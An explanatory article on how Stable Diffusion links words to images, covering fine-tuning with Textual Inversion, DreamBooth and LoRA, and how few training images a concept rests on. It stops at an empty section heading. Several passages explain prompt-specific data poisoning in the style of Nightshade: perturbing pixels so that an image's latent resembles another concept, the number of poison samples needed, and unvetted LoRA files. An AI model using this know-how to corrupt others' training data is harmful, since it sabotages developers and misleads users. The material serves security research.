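# How small amounts of training data change what Stable Diffusion draws for a given word: fine-tuning, prompt-specific poisoning and the security of open image models

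## How Stable Diffusion turns words into pictures

Stable Diffusion is a family of computer models that draw a picture from a written description, called the prompt. CompVis, a research group in Munich, and its partners released the first version in 2022. Anyone can download the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so people run it at home, retrain it and share the altered copies.

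A hundred or so specially altered images can make an image model draw cats when the prompt asks for a dog, even though these models are trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Nightshade*. They took finished models, including two versions of Stable Diffusion, and updated each on 100,000 ordinary image-caption pairs plus the altered images. There was roughly one altered image for every thousand in the update, and about one for every six million in the original training set. Explaining this result has to begin with how the model connects words to images.

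### From pixels to latents

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce the computing needed for training. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and much of their training went into detail that nobody notices. The most powerful of them could take 150 to 1,000 days to train on one high-end graphics card.

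Their solution was an autoencoder, a pair of networks that they trained beforehand. The encoder compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent (z in the formulas below), and the decoder turns a latent back into an image. In the first Stable Diffusion, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per position. A 512 by 512 picture with three colour values per pixel holds 786,432 numbers, and its latent holds 16,384, 48 times fewer.

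Compressing images more speeds up training but discards more detail. Rombach and colleagues trained comparable models at compression factors from 1 (no compression) to 32. Training was very slow at factors of 1 and 2, and at 32 the encoder discarded too much detail for the model to produce good pictures. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well.

Between the encoder and the decoder, Stable Diffusion works only with latents. This matters for poisoning because small changes to the pixels of a dog picture can bring its latent close to that of a cat, while a person still sees a dog. Shan and colleagues use this method to make their altered images.

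### From words to vectors

A second network, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions to produce similar vectors for an image and text that fits it.

Rombach and colleagues had trained their own text encoder together with the rest of the system. Stable Diffusion's developers instead used CLIP's pretrained text encoder and kept it fixed, so their training changed how the rest of the model uses the vector for "dog" but not the vector itself.

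### Learning to remove noise

The drawing itself is the job of the denoising network, a U-Net: a network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again, with links between matching stages. To train it, one takes the latent of a training image, adds random noise, and adjusts the network's weights so that it predicts the noise better. The quantity to be lowered, the loss, is

L = 𝔼 [ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]

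Here ε is the noise, drawn at random from a normal distribution. The step t, a number between 1 and some maximum (1,000 in SDXL), sets how much noise is added, and z_t is the latent with that much noise in it. The caption is y, and τ(y) is the set of vectors the text encoder produces from it. ε_θ is the noise predicted by the network, whose weights are θ. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between the true and predicted noise, and 𝔼 is the average over images, captions, noise and steps.

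To draw an image, the model starts from a latent of pure noise. The U-Net predicts the noise in the latent, a fixed rule removes part of that noise, and these two steps repeat tens of times (CompVis used 50 rounds in its evaluation). The decoder then turns the result into pixels in a single pass.

The loss does not measure whether a caption is true. If the caption is "a dog" and the latent encodes a cat, lowering the loss trains the model to recover cats when it is given the vectors for "dog". A word keeps its meaning only as long as training on the images paired with it keeps adjusting the weights toward that meaning.

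One more device strengthens the effect of the prompt. In the later stages of version 1 the developers left out the caption for 10% of the training examples, so the same network can also predict noise with no prompt at all. At each drawing step the program computes both predictions and combines them, by a formula that Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, set out:

guided prediction = (1 + w) · (prediction with prompt) − w · (prediction without prompt)

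Guidance multiplies the difference the words make by 1 + w, where the guidance strength w is zero or more. It therefore amplifies whatever the network associates with "dog", including a wrong association.

### Where the words enter

The token vectors reach the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, which sit at several depths of the network. Each computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

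with Q = W_Q φ(z_t), K = W_K τ(y) and V = W_V τ(y).

The queries Q come from the image through φ(z_t), the U-Net's intermediate representation of the noisy latent at that layer, laid out as a list of N positions. The keys K and values V come from the prompt through the M token vectors in τ(y). W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned weight matrices, with a separate set for every layer, and d is the length of each query and key vector.

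The product QKᵀ (ᵀ swaps K's rows and columns) is a table with a row for every position in the image and a column for every token, and each entry measures how well the two match. Dividing by √d keeps these scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. The softmax function turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V gives every position a weighted mixture of the tokens' values. Roughly speaking, the keys determine where in the picture a word acts and the values determine what it adds there. For example, if the prompt is "dog in snow" and the weights at one position near the centre are 0.8 for "dog", 0.05 for "in" and 0.15 for "snow", that position receives mostly the value vector for "dog", with a small contribution from "snow".

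A cross-attention map is a grey image made by averaging one token's attention weights over the drawing steps. It is brightest where the token had the most influence. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses these maps to compare healthy and poisoned models.

In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, cross-attention is the only route from the prompt into the U-Net. Podell and colleagues gave SDXL, the larger model that followed, a second route by summarizing the whole prompt in a single vector and adding it to the signal that carries the noise level.

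### Pretraining, continued training and fine-tuning

Pretraining starts from random weights. Version 1.1 was trained for 237,000 steps at 256 by 256 pixels and 194,000 more at 512 by 512. CompVis reports 2,048 image-caption pairs per step, so training used about 880 million pairs, counting repeats. Version 1 as a whole took 150,000 hours of graphics-card time, and Shan and colleagues put the cost at about $600,000.

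Training from scratch is so expensive that developers seldom start over. Instead, they take a finished model and update it on a large batch of further data, which is called continued training. Most early versions of Stable Diffusion were made this way. Version 1.2 resumed from 1.1, and both 1.3 and 1.4 resumed from 1.2, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*. Version 1.5 also began from 1.2 and ran for another 595,000 steps, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. The poisoning experiments imitate continued training on a much smaller scale, with an update on 100,000 pairs, compared with 515,000 steps for version 1.2.

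Fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen dataset, for instance 10 to 20 pictures by one artist. Often the user leaves the model's own weights alone and trains an adapter, usually a LoRA, which is a small file of extra weights to load alongside the model. (The terms vary. Ding and colleagues say "fine-tuning" for any training that starts from an existing model, continued training included.)

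Training normally leaves the autoencoder and text encoder frozen. Pretraining and continued training change the U-Net. Fine-tuning may change all of the U-Net or only some layers, while an adapter leaves the U-Net's original weights unchanged. Some fine-tuning methods also change the text encoder or add a new word vector to it. Developers also replace frozen parts between generations. Stable Diffusion 2 has a retuned decoder, and Podell and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for SDXL.

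Data poisoning means adding samples to a training set to change what a model learns. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A model poisoned to draw cats for "dog" does so without a special trigger, because it has learned to associate the everyday word itself with cats.

### Counting wrong pictures

An experiment of this kind produces far more images than people can inspect, so researchers mostly use CLIP to classify them. Shan and colleagues generate 1,000 images for each poisoned concept. CLIP compares each image with a list of 91 objects or 30 art styles and picks the closest label. The attack success rate is the share of images whose label differs from the concept in the prompt. Unpoisoned models already produce such mismatches up to 8% of the time, which is the baseline for judging an attack. The test is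 lenient about image quality, since a dog with six legs may still be labeled a dog. In the first round of experiments, human raters generally judged the attacks more successful than CLIP did, which suggests that the automatic figure doesn't overstate their success.

Other studies report CLIP similarity, or CLIP score, which is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for an image and its prompt. A higher score means a better fit. Unlike classification, this method needs no list of labels, but it measures the degree of fit rather than assigning the image to a class.

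The Fréchet Inception Distance, FID, measures something else, namely how closely a whole set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. Inception, an image classifier trained on the photo collection ImageNet, turns every image into a feature vector. One computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ (how the features vary together) for the real set r and the generated set g, and then

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

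where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better.

FID can be a very poor guide to which images people prefer. When Podell and colleagues asked users to choose among four options, users picked SDXL with an extra refinement stage 48.4% of the time and plain SDXL 36.9%, against 7.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.7% for 2.1. Yet on 10,000 captioned photographs, SDXL had the worst FID of the three models, and its CLIP score was only slightly better than the others'.

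FID is safer for comparing closely related models. Shan and colleagues use it that way to check a small model they trained on a million pairs, which scores 17.5, compared with 16.8 for a version trained on the full set of more than 3.3 million. Even then, FID is an average over all the images, so it would barely change if a model drew realistic cats for "dog" but got every other word right.

### Which models the evidence comes from

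Most published experiments on changing single concepts use one of three generations of Stable Diffusion. The sizes below are from Podell and colleagues.

| | 1.4 / 1.5 | 2.0 / 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the U-Net | 860 million | 865 million | 2.6 billion |
| Text encoder | CLIP ViT-L | OpenCLIP ViT-H | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG |
| Numbers per token vector | 768 | 1,024 | 2,048 |

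OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP. Because the text encoder changed, a word has different vectors in versions 1 and 2, so an adapter made for one version doesn't work with the next.

By 2026, people who run image models at home have many alternatives to Stable Diffusion. Xakep's *Прорыв или нет?* (2026), a survey in the Russian trade press, covers FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 from Black Forest Labs, Qwen-Image from Alibaba, Z-Image and more than a dozen others. According to the survey, SDXL remained popular for so long because for years it was the only model that an ordinary home graphics card could train as well as run. Users made thousands of retrained versions of it. FLUX.1 dev followed prompts much better, but it was a distilled model, one trained to reproduce another model's output with less computation, and it tended to break down when retrained extensively.

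Many newer models, including FLUX, also use flow matching, a variant of diffusion that learns a straight path from noise to image and needs fewer steps (University of Virginia course guide, 2026). Measurements on Stable Diffusion are therefore only indirect evidence about these models.

Retraining at home has, if anything, become more practical. Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.1 has 7 billion weights in its image-generating part and runs on an older consumer graphics card such as the RTX 3090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a smaller model, released in October, with 5.6 billion weights. It comes in a distilled version for speed and a base version for fine-tuning.

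## Fine-tuning on a handful of images

Stable Diffusion can draw dogs but not a particular person's dog, because no caption describes that dog precisely enough. In August 2022 two research groups published methods that get around this with only three to five photographs. Textual Inversion adds one word to the model's vocabulary and leaves the network unchanged, while DreamBooth retrains the network. LoRA, developed for language models a year earlier, reduces the computing resources such retraining needs, so people can do it at home.

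### Textual Inversion: one new word

The text encoder first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector per token. It then processes these vectors together, so the vector it passes to the U-Net for "dog" also depends on the other words in the prompt. In *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), Gal, Alaluf and colleagues added one entry to the table.

The user picks a placeholder, written S\*, for the new concept. Its vector starts as a copy of the vector for a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture". The program pairs the photographs with stock captions chosen at random from a list, such as "a photo of a S\*" or "a close-up photo of the S\*". Training then lowers the usual loss, except that it adjusts only the new vector. With v for that vector, and τ_v for the text encoder when the table contains v, the aim is

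v\* = arg min_v 𝔼 [ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ_v(y))‖² ]

In Stable Diffusion 1, v would hold just 768 numbers, while the U-Net's 860 million weights stay frozen.

Gal and colleagues ran 5,000 steps on two graphics cards, which took about two hours per concept. They used an earlier latent diffusion model by Rombach and colleagues, with 1.4 billion weights. To measure likeness, they generated 64 images from "a photo of S\*" and compared them with the training photographs by CLIP similarity. The generated images scored about as well as randomly chosen training photographs would have. As Gal and colleagues acknowledge, this score somewhat overstates the likeness, because CLIP is not very sensitive to exact shape, which the method often got wrong.

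A vector far from those of real words reproduced the photographs better, but the images then followed the rest of the prompt, for instance "on the moon", less closely. Using two or three new words instead of one didn't improve the likeness much and also made the images follow prompts less closely. In a test with 1 to 25 photographs of a single sculpture, larger sets moved the vector further from those of real words and hardly improved the likeness. About five photographs worked best.

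The method can also learn a style, if the captions read "a painting in the style of S\*". Gal and colleagues warned that people could use it to copy artists without their consent. Glaze, a tool that alters pictures before artists post them, is meant to hinder such copying. In another test, Gal and colleagues used a small, diverse set of pictures to learn a new word for "doctor". Images generated with the new word showed more variety in perceived gender and ethnicity. The model's own word "doctor" did not change, because Textual Inversion alters neither the network nor any existing entry in the table.

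### DreamBooth: retraining the network

Gal and colleagues froze the network because fine-tuning on a few examples typically makes a model forget what it learned before. In *DreamBooth* (2022), Ruiz, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the network instead and found that, with careful settings, large diffusion models could learn a new subject surprisingly well.

Every photograph gets the same caption, an identifier followed by an ordinary noun, for example "a [V] dog". An English word such as "special" makes a poor identifier because training first has to undo the word's existing meaning. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" is little better because the tokenizer may split it into single letters, which the model also already associates with things. Ruiz and colleagues therefore searched the tokenizer's vocabulary for rare tokens and used sequences of one to three of them as identifiers.

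Training then lowers the ordinary loss on these image-caption pairs. Ruiz and colleagues got the best likeness by adjusting all layers of the network. In Stable Diffusion this means the U-Net and possibly the text encoder. About 1,000 steps were enough and took five minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. This produces a complete altered copy of the model.

The evaluation covered 30 subjects (21 objects and 9 pets), with four images generated for each of 25 prompts per subject. It measured likeness with CLIP and with DINO, an image network trained without labels. DINO is better than CLIP at telling apart two individuals of the same kind, such as two yellow clocks. Scores are average cosine similarities, so higher is better.

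| | Likeness (DINO) | Likeness (CLIP) | Fit to prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of the subject | 0.774 | 0.885 | – |
| DreamBooth on Imagen, Google's own model | 0.696 | 0.812 | 0.306 |
| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion | 0.668 | 0.803 | 0.305 |
| Textual Inversion on Stable Diffusion | 0.569 | 0.780 | 0.255 |

Both likeness scores correlate only weakly with people's preferences (0.32 for DINO and 0.27 for CLIP), so the user study is better evidence. Ruiz and colleagues showed 72 people pairs of images made with DreamBooth and Textual Inversion on Stable Diffusion. The majority vote favoured DreamBooth for likeness in 68% of cases and Textual Inversion in 22%. For fit to the prompt, the figures were 81% and 12%. Part of the gap may come from the settings, because Ruiz and colleagues ran Textual Inversion with settings that Gal and colleagues had chosen for a different model.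 Still, the gap is large and agrees with what Gal and colleagues themselves reported about shapes.

### LoRA: a small correction to a large matrix

Storing a complete model for every dog is wasteful. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had faced the same problem with GPT-3, a language model that takes up 350 GB per copy. They kept each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learned a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

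W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and training begins from the unaltered model.

The value matrix W_V in one of the widest cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1 turns a token vector of 768 numbers into 1,280 numbers, so it has 1,280 × 768 = 983,040 weights. A LoRA of rank 4 for this matrix has 1,280 × 4 = 5,120 weights in B and 4 × 768 = 3,072 in A. The total is 8,192, or 1/120 as many as in W_V.

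When the correction has rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. For a token vector x, the layer computes W₀x as before and adds (a · x) b. The number a · x measures how far x points in the direction of a, and so sets how much of b the layer adds. In a value matrix, the correction therefore amounts to adding a particular feature to the picture to the extent that a particular concept is in the prompt. This is close to what associating a word with a new appearance requires.

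Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288. Using rank 4 and adapting only the query and value matrices shrank the file from 350 GB to 35 MB. They tested only language models, so these figures don't show what rank an image model needs.

The best evidence that LoRA works for image models is how many people use it. According to a case study by the cloud company Runpod, cited in *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), users of one sharing site, Civitai, trained 868,069 LoRAs a month. According to the same paper, a LoRA file is usually between 2 and 200 MB, and the user can set how strongly it acts, typically from 0 to 1. Many come with a trigger word, which works like DreamBooth's identifier. People download these files, combine them and upload the results, but they have little means of checking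 what else a file might do.

The method also works on newer open models. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025) describes training a LoRA on a single graphics card with peak memory use under about 10 GB, by storing the frozen base weights at reduced precision. NVIDIA's *Train a concept LoRA on FLUX.2 Klein with AI Toolkit* uses a toy and a graphics card as its two sample concepts. They appear in its example prompt as "tjtoy toy" and "sparkgpu gpu", following the identifier-and-noun pattern that Ruiz and colleagues used in 2022.

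Researchers have also begun to skip the training run for each new subject. *LoFA* (2025) presents a network that predicts the weights of a LoRA directly, which cuts the time from hours to seconds. The paper reports results that match or beat those of individually trained LoRAs. Someone has to train the predicting network first, but that training then serves many users.

### Two hundred passes over the same photograph

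If a DreamBooth run uses five photographs, one per step, the network trains on each photograph 200 times over 1,000 steps.

Most images get far fewer passes in pretraining than in the DreamBooth run. According to CompVis, the second stage of version 1.1 used 170 million high-resolution images. Its 194,000 steps of 2,048 images make 397 million passes, or about 2.3 per image. A photograph in the DreamBooth run gets about 86 times as many. The first stage drew on laion2B-en, a collection of more than two billion images with English captions, and its 485 million passes could cover less than a quarter of them.

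It also has more influence on each pass. In pretraining, every step averages over 2,048 images, so a single picture of a dog contributes one part in 2,048 to the adjustment. When fine-tuning uses one image per step, that image determines the whole adjustment. How much the weights change also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Ruiz and colleagues used a low rate for Stable Diffusion, 0.000005. Still, each image's larger share of the adjustment explains how five photographs can have a lasting effect on a network already trained on hundreds of millions of images.

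Other runs are just as concentrated on a few images. *T-LoRA* (2025) fine-tunes FLUX.1-dev with ordinary LoRA on a single image for 400 steps at a batch size of one, so the network trains on that image 400 times. The Textual Inversion experiments run for 5,000 steps with batches of four, so five photographs would each be used at least 4,000 times.

Each pass uses fresh noise at a random noise level, and the model learns much more from some passes than from others. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* The noise level in that model runs from 0 to 1,000, and most learning took place below about 700. When the latent is almost pure noise, the network can predict the noise by returning its input, so there is little error to correct. When there is almost no noise, the network can't identify it, so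 its best prediction is close to zero whatever the prompt. The new word vector barely changes in either case. If training draws all noise levels equally often, roughly a third of the passes contribute little to the new word.

### When "dog" comes to mean one dog

Repetition on this scale also teaches the model things that the user didn't intend. If all five photographs show the dog on the same sofa, the model can lower the loss by learning to draw the sofa whenever the prompt contains "[V] dog", because nothing in the data indicates whether the identifier refers to the dog or the sofa. This is called overfitting, and it means that the model reproduces the backgrounds and poses of the training pictures instead of drawing the subject in new ones.

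Overfitting can begin before the model has learned the subject. In an example from *T-LoRA*, after 200 steps of ordinary LoRA training on a picture of a cat, the output included a flower from the training picture, but the cat was still wrong. The paper's modified LoRA took slightly longer to learn the concept but copied much less of the position and background.

The second side effect is that the word "dog" loses its general meaning. After enough training, the plain prompt "a dog" produces the dog in the photographs. The caption "a [V] dog" contains the word "dog", and nothing in the loss restricts the new information to "[V]", so the weights that respond to "dog" change too. The training data contains no images of other dogs that would reverse this change.

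When Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned a model on images of one dog without any safeguard, it drew that dog for the prompt "a dog", whereas the original model had drawn many kinds of dogs. They call this language drift, a term from research on language models that lose general knowledge of language during fine-tuning.

Their remedy is to have the model practise ordinary dogs at the same time. Before fine-tuning, the unaltered model generates about 1,000 images for the prompt "a dog". Training then combines two errors, one on a photograph of the subject and one on a generated dog:

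L = 𝔼 [ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ("a [V] dog"))‖² + λ ‖ε′ − ε_θ(z′_t′, t′, τ("a dog"))‖² ]

Here z is the latent of a photograph and z′ is the latent of a generated image, each with its own noise and noise level. The second term is the prior-preservation loss, and λ sets its weight. Ruiz and colleagues used λ = 1. (They wrote the formula for a network that predicts the clean image instead of the noise, with an additional weight for each noise level, but the principle is the same.) If every step uses one photograph and one generated image, 1,000 steps use each generated dog about once and each of the five photographs 200 times. With λ = 1, the generated images as a group then have the same weight in training as the photographs.

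Ruiz and colleagues tested the remedy on Imagen with 15 subjects. To measure drift, they generated images of each subject's class, such as random dogs, and computed the DINO similarity between these images and the real photographs of the subject. A high value means the model now draws dogs in general to look like the one in the photographs.

| Imagen, 15 subjects | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
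|---|---|---|
| Similarity of ordinary class images to the subject | 0.664 | 0.493 |
| Likeness of images meant to show the subject | 0.712 | 0.684 |
| Variety among images for the same prompt | 0.371 | 0.391 |

Without the prior-preservation loss, images meant to show any dog resembled the training photographs nearly as much as images meant to show the subject did (similarity scores of 0.664 and 0.712). Adding the loss clearly widened this gap and slightly increased variety, but it made images of the subject slightly less like the photographs. The comparison doesn't include a score for the unaltered model, so it doesn't show how much drift remained.

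Later work suggests that the problem isn't solved. *APT* (2025) notes that training with such additional images often still leads to overfitting. In its example, an unaltered model given the prompt "a photo of a backpack" may well include a person carrying it. A fine-tuned model can lose this association between backpacks and the settings where they normally appear. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) still lists language drift and overfitting among recurring challenges.

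The vector learned for a new word may also move away from its intended meaning during training. *Mitigating Semantic Collapse in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment* (2025) describes this problem and proposes a correction that needs no further training.

The prior-preservation loss only retrains the model on the noun in the caption. *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization* (2024) tested for wider changes by running customised models and their base model on 10,000 prompts written by real users. The outputs changed in many ways, and the model sometimes confused one kind of object with another. Such damage is reversible with a LoRA, because removing the file restores the base model.

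### What the model already knows

Fine-tuning can work with so few images because the model has already learned most of what it needs. Textual Inversion gives the clearest evidence, since it keeps the network frozen and training only finds a vector for S\*. The network could already draw whatever that vector makes it draw.

Ruiz and colleagues tested how much DreamBooth relies on what the model had already learned by changing the noun in the caption for five subjects. The DINO likeness was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. Calling a backpack a "can" sometimes produced cylindrical backpacks. The photographs were the same each time, so the difference comes from what the model already associated with the noun. Those associations also let the model draw views missing from the photographs, such as a plausible view of a cat from behind after training on four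 pictures taken from the front.

The number of photographs needed seems to depend on how familiar the subject is to the model. Ruiz and colleagues trained on one to five pictures each of a corgi and an unusual backpack. The likeness score for the corgi was 0.798 with one picture and peaked at 0.876 with four. The backpack's score rose from 0.494 with one picture to 0.604 with four. These are only two subjects, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model had already seen many corgis and few backpacks of that kind.

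Even before any fine-tuning, a model may link an unknown word to roughly the right part of an image. Styborski and colleagues took a picture of an object the model hadn't learned and wrote a caption that described the rest of the scene, with an untrained token for the object. They replaced the token's vector with random others and recorded where in the image the predicted noise changed. At middle noise levels, it changed mainly on the unknown object, probably because the caption's other words already accounted for the background, although the experiment doesn't establish this reason.

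So teaching the model a new concept mostly means linking a word to visual features it already has. But Textual Inversion, which provides only this link, misses exact shapes that DreamBooth gets right. Reproducing a particular object faithfully seems to require some change to the network itself, and an unfamiliar object probably requires a larger change.

These experiments provide much less evidence about whether a stranger could change what a model draws for a word by slipping images into someone else's training data. In fine-tuning, the user chooses every image, writes every caption and decides how long to train. The meaning of "dog" drifts in a run that contains no other dogs, and the prior-preservation results show how much it helps to put some back. An altered image in a developer's training set is mixed with all the correctly captioned dogs in that set, and the model trains on it a few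 times instead of 200. Its chance of changing what the model draws depends on how many correct images the set contains for the word.

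## How many training images a concept rests on

Only a small part of a large training set teaches the model what a dog looks like. A photograph captioned "bridge at night" changes how the network responds to "bridge" and "night" but has little effect on "dog". Any one concept appears in only a tiny share of the data, which Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. They consider it the reason their poisoning attack is possible.

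### Counting words in captions

Sparsity was measured in LAION-Aesthetic, an open dataset of about 600 million image-caption pairs. Its captions contain 22,833 different valid English words, and the nouns among them served as the concepts. A concept's word frequency is the share of pairs whose caption contains the word. Over 92% of the concepts had a word frequency below 0.04%, or fewer than 240,000 images each. "Dog" is more common than most, at about 0.1%, or 600,000 images.

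A caption about a puppy also teaches the model something about dogs, so Shan and colleagues computed a second figure, the semantic frequency. It adds the pairs for every related concept C′ to those for the concept C itself. Two concepts count as related if

‖e(C) − e(C′)‖ < 4.8

where e(C) is the vector that CLIP's text encoder produces for C and the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. The cut-off of 4.8 comes from measured distances between synonyms. Semantic frequencies are higher, but over 92% of concepts still fall below 0.2%, or 1.2 million images.

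The words in the table are among those people use most often in prompts on Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Each number of images is the listed percentage of 600 million pairs.

| Concept | Word frequency | Images | Semantic frequency | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 1.3 million | 1.69% | 10 million |
| portrait | 0.17% | 1.0 million | 3.28% | 20 million |
| dragon | 0.049% | 290,000 | 0.104% | 620,000 |
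| anime | 0.027% | 160,000 | 0.036% | 220,000 |
| neon | 0.024% | 140,000 | 0.93% | 5.6 million |
| alien | 0.0087% | 52,000 | 0.012% | 72,000 |

"Anime" and "neon" appear in about the same number of captions, but when related words are also counted, "neon" has 26 times as many images as "anime". Including related words therefore changes the count a lot for some words and very little for others.

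Shan and colleagues write that a concept generally has training samples "on the order of thousands". That fits the small model they trained from scratch on a million pairs, in which each target concept (the concept under attack) had 2,260 related samples on average, but not the finished models they attacked, where the average was 986,000. Both averages are a tiny share of the training data, though neither is a tiny number of images.

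### How many images it takes to learn a face or a style

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for what they call the imitation threshold, the smallest number of images of a person, or of an artist's work, that a model must be trained on to produce recognisable pictures of that person's face or in that artist's style.

The direct experiment would be to train a series of models from scratch, each with a different number of images of the same person, and find the smallest number that lets a model draw the face correctly. Verma and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single concept with 100,000 images. Instead, they compared different people within each of three existing models, Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1. They treated a person with 50 images in the training data as a substitute for a star whose images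 had been cut to 50.

This substitution assumes that people with the same number of images are equally easy for the model to learn, that no other factor affects both the number of images and the quality of the imitation, and that each image of a person contributes equally to what the model learns.

The study counted the training images that show each of 1,600 people or their art, with 400 names in each of four groups: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. It searched the training captions for each name and downloaded up to 100,000 of the matching images. A face-recognition network, or for artists a network that compares art styles, then checked these images against reference pictures. Multiplying the share of confirmed images by the number of matching captions gave the count. On average, only 60% of the images whose caption mentioned a concept showed it.

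Each model generated 1,000 images per name from five prompts. The imitation score is the similarity between these images and the ten training images they most resembled, as measured by the same kind of network. Comparing them with all of a person's training images would penalise a model that had learned only one of that person's looks. The generated pictures of Samuel L. Jackson, for example, all show him middle-aged and bald. Verma and colleagues then sorted the names by number of training images and used a standard statistical algorithm to find the point where the average score first jumps.

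| Images at the first jump | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

*How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma et al., 2025), the later journal version, gives a range of 200 to 700 images in its abstract.

People mostly agreed with the automatic result. Fifteen participants judged whether generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of them below the threshold, were adequate likenesses. Their judgements matched the threshold in 82.5% of cases. Agreement was 95% for styles, but this figure is based on one art expert's judgements of 20 artists' styles.

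The assumptions are harder to defend. To test the first, Verma and colleagues compared concepts whose counts differed by fewer than ten images and found almost no average difference in their scores. But positive and negative differences cancel out in such an average, so individual pairs could still differ a lot. Their own results suggest that the third assumption is probably false. Politicians have a lower threshold than celebrities, and among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians also have about twice as many pictures that show them alone. Cacee Cobb has 706 images in the data, well above the threshold, but she is alone in only six of them, and the model draws her badly.

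It is also unclear why version 2.1 needs more images. Verma and colleagues suspect its different text encoder, because versions 1.1 to 1.5 share an encoder and have almost the same threshold for politicians. But those versions also share their original training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the data.

Learning can continue past the thresholds. For celebrities, the algorithm detected a second jump at 8,571 images in version 1.5 and at 9,650 in version 2.1.

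On the other hand, version 1.1 did not train on all the images in the count, because its roughly 880 million passes covered only part of a dataset of 2.3 billion. If celebrity photographs came up as often as any others, 364 images in the dataset would amount to about 140 passes. That is fewer than the 1,000 in a typical DreamBooth run, and each has far less influence than a DreamBooth pass. A hundred poison samples (planted image-caption pairs) seem less negligible compared with 140 passes than with 600 million.

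### Each further gain takes ten times the data

Beyond the threshold, more images continue to help, but each one helps less. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured this for 4,029 concepts. They counted an image only if its caption contained the word and an image-tagging network also found the concept in the picture. Performance then followed a log-linear trend:

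performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of images)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and task, so every tenfold increase in images adds about the same amount, b.

The evidence is strongest for CLIP models, which recognise things in photographs instead of drawing them. One such model, trained on 12 million image-caption pairs, correctly classified 26% of test images for concepts with 1 to 10 training images, 32% for 10 to 100, 46% for 100 to 1,000 and 57% for 1,000 to 10,000. This trend can't be explained only by common concepts having more near-copies of the test images in the training data, because it persisted when the 50 million images most similar to the tests were excluded, and also in models trained only on synthetic images and captions.

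The evidence is weaker for image generators. Udandarao and colleagues tested 24 of them, most based on Stable Diffusion, but their main chart plots an aesthetic score, and a beautiful picture of a cat would score well even if the prompt asked for a dog. The trend was also less pronounced than for CLIP, and existing human ratings of the images were inconsistent.

They therefore ran a small study of their own, in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew headshots of 360 people named in the captions and six volunteers compared them with real photographs. Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of the number of captions naming the person. They also generated pictures of 25 very rare concepts and 25 more frequent ones, and looked up the real photograph most similar to each picture. That photograph showed the intended concept less often for the rare concepts, by 13 percentage points with SDXL and 11 with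 Stable Diffusion 2. Together, these tests are decent evidence that the models draw rare concepts less accurately, but they don't establish exactly how accuracy varies with the number of captions.

Later work is consistent with this. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared natural images with the output of four generators, using a network that breaks images down into recurring visual features, which it treated as concepts. Features that are rare in natural images tended to show larger discrepancies in the generated ones. However, these features are not words in a prompt, and their frequencies come from a collection of natural images, not from each model's own training captions. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) compared common and rare concepts from a training set, and the rare ones generally scored higher on its measure of imbalance.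 That measure reflects how the network responds to pure noise and does not directly show whether the finished picture is right.

### Whether rare concepts are easier to change

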